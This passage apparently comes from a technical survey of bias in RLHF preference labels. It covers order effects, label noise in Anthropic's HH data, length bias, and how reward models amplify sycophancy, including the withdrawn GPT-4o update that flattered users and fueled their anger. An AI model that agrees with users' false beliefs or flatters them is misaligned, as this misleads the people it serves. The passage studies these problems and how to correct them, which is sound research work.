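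Labelers' judgments also change with the order in which they see the items, according to *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found in three crowdsourced datasets that one item's label affects the next, and that a poor item can raise or lower the score of the item after it. If all labelers see the same order, this effect becomes a shared bias. Giving each labeler a different random order doesn't prevent the effect, but it turns most of it into random error.

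### Regressing labels on features

Experiments require new labels. A regression can search the labels a developer already has for several biases at once:

ln[P(first) / P(second)] = b₀ + b₁·length + b₂·agreement + b₃·formatting + b₄·quality.

Each feature is the value for the first answer shown minus the value for the second. "Agreement" means agreement with the user. The constant b₀ measures position bias, because it gives the odds of choosing the first answer when the two are otherwise equal.

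The estimates depend on which features the regression includes. If longer answers tend to be more complete and the regression has no measure of completeness, b₁ will include the value of completeness. Estimates of position bias can have the same problem. Labelers for Wang and colleagues preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favored whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Scores for each answer's helpfulness had a similar gap, which fits both explanations. Randomly assigning answers to positions would have distinguished these explanations.

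Balancing the order of replies is just as important when testing a model. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which reported 95.2% accuracy for a preference evaluator. The test always showed the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favor the first reply. Its accuracy on training pairs in random order was only 60% to 70%.

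A regression can also show how much of labelers' behavior a few features explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed features from labeled examples, such as relevance to the user and unwarranted personal assumptions, and the researchers fitted a weight for each. Using 291 pairs with clear preferences, the regression predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked directly which answer the person would prefer. People repeated about 74% of their own clear choices, which by the earlier formula means that they followed their usual preference about 85% of the time. The best possible predictor would therefore be right roughly 85% of the time, so these features capture a good part of what is predictable.

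A good fit doesn't show that any of the weights is a bias, because b₁, like the 0.41 in the earlier length example, combines value and bias. A developer can use the regression to choose which features to examine by experiment or by asking labelers to reconsider.

### Drift over time and the evidence on fatigue

The effect of time on task is hard to isolate because labelers usually see different items late in a project, work at different hours and learn with practice. A good test shuffles the items and includes some with known answers throughout. If labelers become more careless as they tire, their accuracy should fall on all the items with known answers, but if they increasingly favor longer answers, it should fall mainly where the right answer is shorter.

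Some declines have been measured, though the clearest one here is in sentiment labels, not preferences. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports that agreement among three labelers fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Runs of identical labels also grew longer over time. Agreement over the whole project was 76, which counts as "excellent" by convention and hides the decline. The median time per label dropped from about 20 seconds to under 9, but speed was a poor warning sign because the largest speed-up came early, while agreement was still high.

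The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the three people had labeled the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when they labeled it within a minute of each other and 65 when they were more than a day apart. The labelers were students, and the later batches, which had longer gaps, coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester. Workload is a plausible cause, but the study can't separate it from fatigue or from the gaps themselves. People who label the same tweet within a minute are probably also working in the same session, so part of their agreement could come from a shared context. The lower agreement in later batches shows that the labels became less consistent, but not that they shifted in a common direction.

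*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found a different pattern with items in random order. After the first fifth of the work, one person's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat. The other's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% on one group of items, but it jumped between two batches labeled on different days and was flat within each batch. Something therefore changed between the days, and the rise wasn't a gradual effect of time on task.

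Labelers themselves report such effects. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said that mood could decide whether a borderline tweet counted as hate speech. Another found labeling hate speech so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. These accounts help show where to look, but they don't establish how many labels changed. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assigns work according to mood and fatigue, but its labelers are simulated and programmed to become more fatigued after a set number of labels, so its results can't confirm that real labelers tire in this way.

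The effect of distress on preference labels is still an untested hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers might carry strain over from safety labeling to preference labeling, or might encounter distressing prompts in the preference work itself. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and it concerns the workers' condition rather than the answers they prefer.

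They make five predictions. The most direct is that labelers will increasingly prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally as their exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires records for individual labelers, which companies and vendors hold. The other predictions are about how finished models behave, for example that unusual warmth will appear mainly in replies to people in distress. Confirming these would be weaker evidence, because a company could have designed its model to behave that way. Labels that stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

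### How much random error reward models tolerate

Reward models can learn from labels with many errors if the errors are random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed 30% of the labels at random in four public datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels shrinks a majority but doesn't overturn it. With 30% reversed, for example, a majority of 80% becomes 62%. A reward model trained on these labels can stay fairly accurate, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. But Shen and colleagues found that the model became less confident as they reversed more labels, with its predicted probabilities moving toward 50%. Policy training also uses the size of the score gap, so the model can give weaker guidance even if it's still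 fairly accurate.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used preferences recorded on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 and replaced up to 100% of the labels with random points on that scale. For any given preference, only three of the seven points favor the other answer, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of preferences. The table gives the scores on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer, where chance is 0.5.

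| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The 75% row is the closest match to the 2024 experiment. Its RewardBench score is 86% of the score with clean labels, which is within the range found in that experiment.

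Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, and RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when it affected every label. But they moved each affected label one point up or down at random, so the changes had no common direction. A one-point move also can't reverse a slight preference, only turn it into a tie. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models tolerate systematic error in the sense used here.

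Errors that share a direction can do more harm than random errors at the same overall rate. Suppose again that 30% of all labels are reversed, but only on pairs in which the better answer is shorter, which make up half the data. On those pairs, 60% of the labels are reversed, so an 80% majority for the better answer becomes a 44% minority. The reward model then learns to prefer the worse answer in half of all pairs. A developer can therefore infer little about the harm from the overall error rate without also knowing where the errors fall.

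### How many labels in Anthropic's HH data are wrong

In real data, the error rate itself is uncertain. Anthropic's HH dataset, named for "helpful" and "harmless", is one of the most widely used public collections of preference labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared its labels with the judgments of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. None of the models agreed with 7.1% of the labels, one to three agreed with 18.7%, four to seven with 37.2%, and all eight with 37.1%.

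They then drew 40 pairs from each of these four groups and had three new people judge each pair, for a total of 480 new annotations. The new labelers could answer that both replies were good or both bad, and had to explain their choices. They supported the original label more often when more of the committee supported it, so the committee's votes reflected something that people also saw. The whole committee rejected the original label for one pair, in which a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original labeler had preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

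The researchers identified six sources of unreliability from the explanations. The first column of figures covers labels that both the whole committee and a majority of the new labelers rejected.

| Source | Committee and new majority reject the label | New majority calls both replies bad | New labelers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
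| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only plain mislabeling is clearly the labeler's error. Different criteria and thresholds are disagreements about what to value, and where both replies were bad, the form was partly at fault for forcing a choice. Even if the new labelers had rejected every label in the committee's 7.1%, plain mislabeling in that group would amount to about 4.6% of the dataset. This estimate rests on at most 40 pairs, and mislabeling also occurs outside that group. The table also doesn't show whether the mistakes were random, because two labelers can make plain mistakes for the same reason. Regressing the committee's disagreements on length and other features would help determine whether they were.

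In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a much higher share of the HH labels, 39.0%, are suspect. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It also flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, another dataset labeled by people, and 47.8% of those in SHP, which consists of preferences between human-written replies on Reddit.

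The figure probably depends on how they presented the data to the program. They count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset, and their method scores answers one at a time. Each answer in a pair seems to have become a separate item, one labeled good and the other bad. If both answers were decent, a program that saw only the rejected one could reasonably call it good and flag its label as wrong, even though the labeler had correctly picked the better of the two.

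Many HH pairs are in fact close. For Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, a language model checked whether the replies in each pair were helpful and harmless, and in 73% of pairs it found no difference between them. They also examined a reward model trained partly on HH, which scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. The same dataset therefore supports very different estimates:

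| Yardstick | Share of HH labels in conflict with it |
|---|---|
| All eight committee models disagree | 7.1% |
| At least five of the eight disagree | 25.8% |
| A reward model trained partly on HH disagrees | 26% |
| Cleanlab flags the sample | 39.0% |
| At least one of the eight disagrees | 62.9% |

The two papers interpret their figures near 26% in opposite ways. Yeh and colleagues take the committee's disagreement with the labels as evidence against the labels. Revel and colleagues treat the labels as correct and call their reward model's disagreement "alignment resistance", a failure of the model. Both figures measure disagreement, and treating either as an error rate requires deciding which side was right. The committee is better evidence than a single model, but its members may have learned the same biases from similar data. Yeh and colleagues accept that even highly rated reward models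 may differ from what people really prefer.

### Which features a reward model has absorbed

A bias in the labels does harm only if the reward model learns it, so a developer should also run the regression on the model's scores. Comparing the two sets of weights shows whether training has weakened a bias or exaggerated it. Revel and colleagues provide a method for the scores. A language model marked each entry for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities the training was meant to reward, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were qualities it might reward by accident. They then fitted

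score = effect of the prompt + sum of (β × feature present).

Each β, which they call a feature imprint, is the change in score associated with a feature when the others stay the same. They compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without the HH data and one with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, a substantial change given that the second model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had learned from the HH labels what their collectors intended, and much of the weight it gave eloquence seems to have come from other sources.

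The first reward model agreed with the labelers on 57% of pairs and the second on 74%, but in 8% of all pairs the first agreed with the labeler and the second did not. The language model agreed with the labelers on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, and on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with them. Either many labels in the second group were wrong, or the language model and the reward models judge helpfulness and harmlessness by similar standards that differ from the labelers'.

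An imprint is a correlation, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which another language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while preserving the meaning. They looked only at pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed. The reward model's agreement with the labelers dropped from 74% to 71%. Only positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected reply rose by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of a misplaced reward than the imprint alone, because the rewriting was meant to change only the tone. A weakness of the experiment is that some of the feature labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

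## How length bias and sycophancy grow in training, and how to correct them

A slight bias in the labels can dominate a policy's answers. Training makes an answer more likely the higher the reward model scores it, so a feature that raises the score a little can spread to most answers. Shapira and colleagues trace this process for sycophancy from the labels to the reward model to the policy, and the same reasoning applies to length.

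### How biased labels produce a reward gap

In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and suggests that the answer is yes. Some possible replies agree with the user and others correct the mistake. A mixed pair contains one of each. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues measure labelers' bias as

B = average of ln[P(agreeing answer chosen) / P(correcting answer chosen)],

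where the average covers the mixed pairs that the reference model would produce. If labelers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is 0.41. If they split evenly, B is zero. Zero is a lenient standard, because the user is wrong in all of these prompts, and labelers who reliably noticed this would have a strongly negative B.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores. The average log-odds over mixed pairs therefore equal the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. With unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, this gap equals B.

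Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, because the few very bad answers lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it. A developer who looks only at the win rate would get the direction of the bias wrong.

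Labelers' choices seldom fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the allowance for error is 0.22, so the gap is still at least 0.18 when the bias is 0.41.

### How a reward gap changes the policy

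The policy that best meets the training objective, with its KL penalty of strength τ, has a known form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(r/τ).

When labelers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the reward model scores long answers 0.405 higher. At τ = 0.2, training weights each answer by exp(5r), so a long answer gains a factor of exp(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6, over a short one. If half of the reference model's answers are long and all else is equal, the odds of a long answer rise from 1:1 to 7.6:1, which makes about 88% of the policy's answers long.

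| Long answers before training | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |

At τ = 1, a policy that starts with an even split ends up matching the labelers' 60%. At lower values of τ, the policy favors length more strongly than the labelers did. Real training pushes toward this optimum but usually stops short of it, so a given run may not reach these figures.

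Shapira and colleagues' general theorem covers answers whose scores vary for many reasons. For any feature of an answer, such as agreement with the user,

change in the feature's average = Cov(feature, exp(r/τ)) / average of exp(r/τ),

with the covariance and the average both taken over the reference model's answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when it covaries with exp(r/τ), that is, when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. For a feature that is either present or absent, the change in its share is

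p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / M,

where p is the feature's share before training, and M₁, M₀ and M are the averages of exp(r/τ) over answers with the feature, answers without it, and all answers. In the length example this is 0.25 × 6.6 / 4.3, or 0.38, which takes the share from 50% to 88%.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the same reward model can make one policy much more sycophantic and leave another almost unchanged. If the reference model corrects a certain mistake every time, p is zero and there is no agreement for training to amplify. The risk is greatest on questions where the reference model agrees with the mistake about half the time.

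When τ is large, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough to predict the direction of change. At smaller values of τ, a few extreme scores can reverse that direction. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correcting answer in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0, agreement has the higher average. At τ = 10, its share rises from 50% to 51%, but at τ = 1 it falls to 15%, because training concentrates on the few high-scoring corrections. The reverse happens if the extreme scores belong to a few very persuasive flattering answers. The results of a short or gentle training run may therefore not predict those of a stronger one.

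A similar theorem covers best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A feature becomes more common if it covaries with the answer's score percentile raised to the power N − 1. As N grows, this gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers.

### Experiments with three open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from public question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer. In others the user challenged the model's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

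The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, the model's answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward gap favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

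The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in warmth, confidence or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers didn't control for this. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as a question about the model's favorite color that suggested blue.

### Evidence that labelers reward agreement

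In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the human labelers' choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

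Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features most predictive of labelers' choices, though not always the most predictive. Labelers also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. But a 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, and training at τ = 0.2 would then raise the share of answers with that feature from 50% to 77%.

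Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on 266 common misconceptions, because a regression can't show whether labelers knew that the agreeable answer was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers, one that supported the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. They couldn't look anything up, and the answers supporting the misconceptions were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

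These workers were judging someone else's misconception, so they had little reason to want flattery. When they chose wrongly, it was most likely because the answer convinced them. A developer could justify overruling such labels on the facts alone, without deciding how much a user's feelings should count.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the supportive answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the supportive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the supportive answer higher 45% of the time. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes, but using the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from another model made some kinds of sycophancy less common.

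In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that a policy can become sycophantic even when the labels favor correction. They asked factual questions of OLMo 3, an open language model with public training data, challenged its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

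An AI judge had picked the better answer in about half of the DPO pairs. In most of the others, a fixed rule counted a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's. The resulting labels did not favor agreement overall, since chosen and rejected answers agreed with users about equally often. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and only 10.6% of the time if it was false. When the researchers removed the 60,000 pairs, out of roughly 260,000, that a tracing method linked most closely to sycophancy, the policy was no less sycophantic.

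The sycophancy came from the models that wrote the answers. Where the fixed rule applied, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. Almost none of the pairs showed a user objecting to an answer, but DPO seems to have taught OLMo 3 to resemble Qwen3-32B in general, including in how it responds to pressure.

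B can predict sycophancy only to a limited extent, because the equation between B and the reward gap assumes that the reward model fits each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model generalizes from one kind of prompt to another. The covariance theorem still holds, because it applies to any reward. Developers should therefore measure the reward gap directly on prompts where users are mistaken, as well as checking the labels for bias.

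Some sycophancy also predates the reward model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Every base model favored an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and more so if that person was a professor. Base models mostly didn't give up a correct answer when the user objected, but this habit appeared after the first round of training on example answers, before any preference labels were used. Later preference training reduced it in Tülu 3, while each further stage increased it in OLMo 2. Correcting labels can't remove a habit that the policy learned from example answers, though training with a reward model that scores the habit low enough might.

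### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began reversing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

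The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company called this explanation an early assessment and published no measurements to support it.

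Adding a reward can change which way training pushes the policy, even if the existing reward models stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores flattery 0.3 lower than candor, and user ratings score it 0.4 higher. Flattery scores 0.16 lower overall if the main reward has 80% of the weight, but 0.05 higher if the two have equal weight. At τ = 0.2, a model that starts out flattering in half its answers ends up doing so in 31% of them in the first case and 56% in the second.

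Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as when users click thumbs up or down, because a labeler who shares a misconception in the prompt will mistake agreement for accuracy. Nobody has tested this yet, but it suggests that user ratings need more correction than ratings from independent labelers.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained to increase, so it was unlikely to show that approval had become a poor measure of quality.

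OpenAI overruled a preference users had expressed when it withdrew the update. It cited the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, which discourages sycophancy. This was a stronger basis than the taste of a few testers because OpenAI had published the rules before the dispute. But the Model Spec didn't establish what each user would have wanted on reflection. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement about the episode, acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

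### How much longer answers get

Research on length also moved from correlations in reward models to the policy's responses growing longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites it, along with later work, as evidence that reward models favor longer responses and that both RLHF and DPO produce wordy policies.

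The effect can still be large in current models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Average answer length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When the rewards were rescaled to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. That was at least as good as ordinary GRPO, so the extra length had added little quality. During training with rescaled rewards, answers first grew longer and then shrank, which suggests that some extra length was useful while the model was still learning.

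### What happens when a correction removes the whole effect of length

Most length corrections are meant to remove the effect of length on the reward model's scores. Whether they should depends on how much of the 0.41 is bias and how much is value, and we can't determine that from labels alone. The table compares the outcomes when half of the reference model's answers are long and τ is 0.2.

| True value of the extra length | Long answers if the reward were right | With no correction | With the full 0.41 removed |
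|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| −0.40 | 12% | 88% | 50% |

If the extra length is worth nothing, full correction is right. If it is worth 0.20, full correction leaves the policy further from the right share than no correction would. A partial correction could do better than full correction or none, but the developer would need trusted labels to choose its size. The corrections below differ mainly in how they estimate the effect of length and in what else they remove.

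### Balanced pairs

A developer can try to balance the data before training by collecting as many pairs in which the better answer is shorter as pairs in which it is longer. This helps a reward model tell length from quality, but it doesn't remove the labelers' bias. The earlier test with known answers used perfectly balanced pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels would still learn a pull of 0.77 toward length.

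To remove length bias, the developer can weight the labels so that longer answers win half the time. If longer answers now win 60% of comparisons, each label favoring the longer answer gets a weight of 0.83 and each label favoring the shorter one gets 1.25. This assumes that longer answers deserve to win half the time. If many of them win because they include a step that the shorter answer left out, the weighting teaches the reward model to penalize missing steps less.

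Another option is to compare only answers of equal length. Labelers then can't favor the longer one, so no label needs overruling. But the comparisons give the reward model no evidence about when a user needs a longer answer, so how it scores length will depend on whatever it learned about other features.

To correct sycophancy, the developer can pair the same two answers with two prompts in which the user states opposite beliefs. The answer that agrees with the user is true for one prompt and false for the other, so a reward model that always favors agreement will be wrong half the time. As with length, this helps only if the labels are mostly right. It works best for questions with definite answers, because adapting to the user may be part of a good reply on matters of opinion.

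The results of Blank and colleagues suggest also balancing the models that write the answers. They trained 15 policies on answers from different pairs of models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. They recommend choosing models with similar rates, for example by drawing answers from a large pool of models. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better, the policy's rate fell to 0.6%. Swapping the labels is a drastic overcorrection because it also rewards the policy for resembling a much weaker model in every other way.

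### A separate score for length

Instead of changing the data, a developer can give the reward model two outputs and train their sum to fit the labels:

r(answer) = quality score + length score.

The training encourages the length score to follow length closely and the quality score to be uncorrelated with length. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone. *CoLD* (2025) describes several related methods. One, from *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, combines a main model that learns what people intended with a second model that captures length bias.

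This approach keeps every label and can capture complicated effects of length, but it assumes that value and length are separable. Good explanations are often longer because they contain more. If the quality score is required to have no correlation with length, some of the credit for completeness moves to the length score, which the developer then discards. Part of a bias can also remain in the quality score, for example if labelers like headings and lists, which tend to make answers longer.

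*CoLD* also describes a method that keeps both scores and recombines them according to the question. It could give length more weight when the user requests a full tutorial than when they ask a yes-or-no question. This avoids treating length as worthless everywhere, but someone still has to decide which questions deserve long answers. Labelers' choices can't settle that if the same bias affects all of them.

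### Regression adjustment and length penalties

A developer who already has a trained reward model can adjust its scores. The simplest way is to fit a line through score against length and subtract the slope:

adjusted score = r(answer) − slope × length.

If scores rise by 0.2 for every 100 tokens, the correction subtracts 0.6 more from an answer that is 300 tokens longer than another. More flexible versions subtract the typical score near each length, so they can handle a length effect that is strong for short answers and weak for long ones. These methods require no new labels or retraining, but they assume that longer answers aren't better on average, so they also remove any real value that comes with length.

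A regression over answers to all questions mixes the effect of length within a question with differences between questions. Difficult questions tend to need longer answers, and a reward model may score answers to some questions higher in general. Only the effect within a question matters for policy training, because training changes which answers the policy gives to each prompt.

A correction for length bias can appear to work overall but leave a bias within individual prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* applied a published regression adjustment to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over all answers. But within individual prompts, all four of the newest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On a set of grade-school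 math problems, all five models favored longer answers after the adjustment, and best-of-N accuracy with one of them dropped by 3.6 percentage points.

A developer can also penalize length directly during policy training, without estimating a slope. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

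The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers higher because they seem confident. The policy can then make up for lost length by sounding more certain. If labelers preferred long answers partly because they expressed uncertainty, the penalty removes something labelers valued along with the padding.

A penalty on length could favor sycophancy, because it takes more words to explain why someone is wrong than to agree with them. Among 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

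Length penalties can also correct too little. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compared two length corrections, a length penalty and a version of DPO with a length term in its loss, with a method that tries to preserve the features people originally preferred through repeated rounds of training. Both corrections shortened answers less than that method did, although it was not designed to target length.

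### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that changes the policy as little as possible. They start with the policy that ordinary training would produce, and require that it agree with a user's false belief no more often than the reference model does. Among all the policies that meet this condition, exactly one is closest to the original in KL divergence. Training produces it if the developer replaces the reward with

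r(answer) − λ × (1 if the answer agrees with a false belief, otherwise 0),

where

λ = τ × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative.

M₁ and M₀ are again the averages of exp(r/τ), here for agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.41 and the penalty cancels the gap. If the reward model already favors correction strongly enough that training won't increase agreement, λ is zero and there is no penalty.

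When scores vary, the penalty may have to be larger than the average gap, because training seeks out the highest scores. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations s₁ for agreeing answers and s₀ for correcting ones, the formula becomes

λ = average gap + (s₁² − s₀²) / (2τ).

With a gap of 0.41, τ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 0.3, λ is 0.81. Half of this penalty offsets the unusually high scores of a few agreeing answers.

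Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It stops average agreement from rising, but agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall below the reference model's level on others. They tested neither version, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

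The guarantee is only that training won't make sycophancy worse. If the reference model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, the corrected policy may do so too. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models often abandon correct answers even before preference training, so the reference model's rate may already be too high.

Applying the penalty also requires knowing when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Users often only imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

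The most damaging mistake would be to penalize agreement with users who are right. Suppose the reward model correctly scores agreement with such a user 0.30 higher than disagreement. At τ = 0.2, a model that starts out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 82% of the time. If the developer also applied the 0.41 penalty here, the model would agree only 37% of the time.

A reward model may also contain more information about the truth than its ordinary scores reflect. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic answers, but it still fell far short of a perfect judge that always identified the truthful answers. On the hardest misconceptions, when selecting the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, the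 ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, and the perfect judge about 25%.

Counting how often a policy changes its answer under pressure can make an overcorrection look like a success. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models hold all their answers more firmly, so they resist good suggestions as well as bad ones. A test of a sycophancy fix should therefore include cases where the user correctly challenges a wrong answer, and count how often the model accepts the correction.

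## Finding wrong labels with confident learning and model committees

The corrections for length and sycophancy start from a known bias. A developer who doesn't know which biases the labels contain can look for individual labels that conflict with a model's predictions and remove or reverse them. This takes little human work and catches many careless mistakes. It works much less well on systematic errors, because a model trained on biased labels tends to predict the biased choice.

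### How confident learning works

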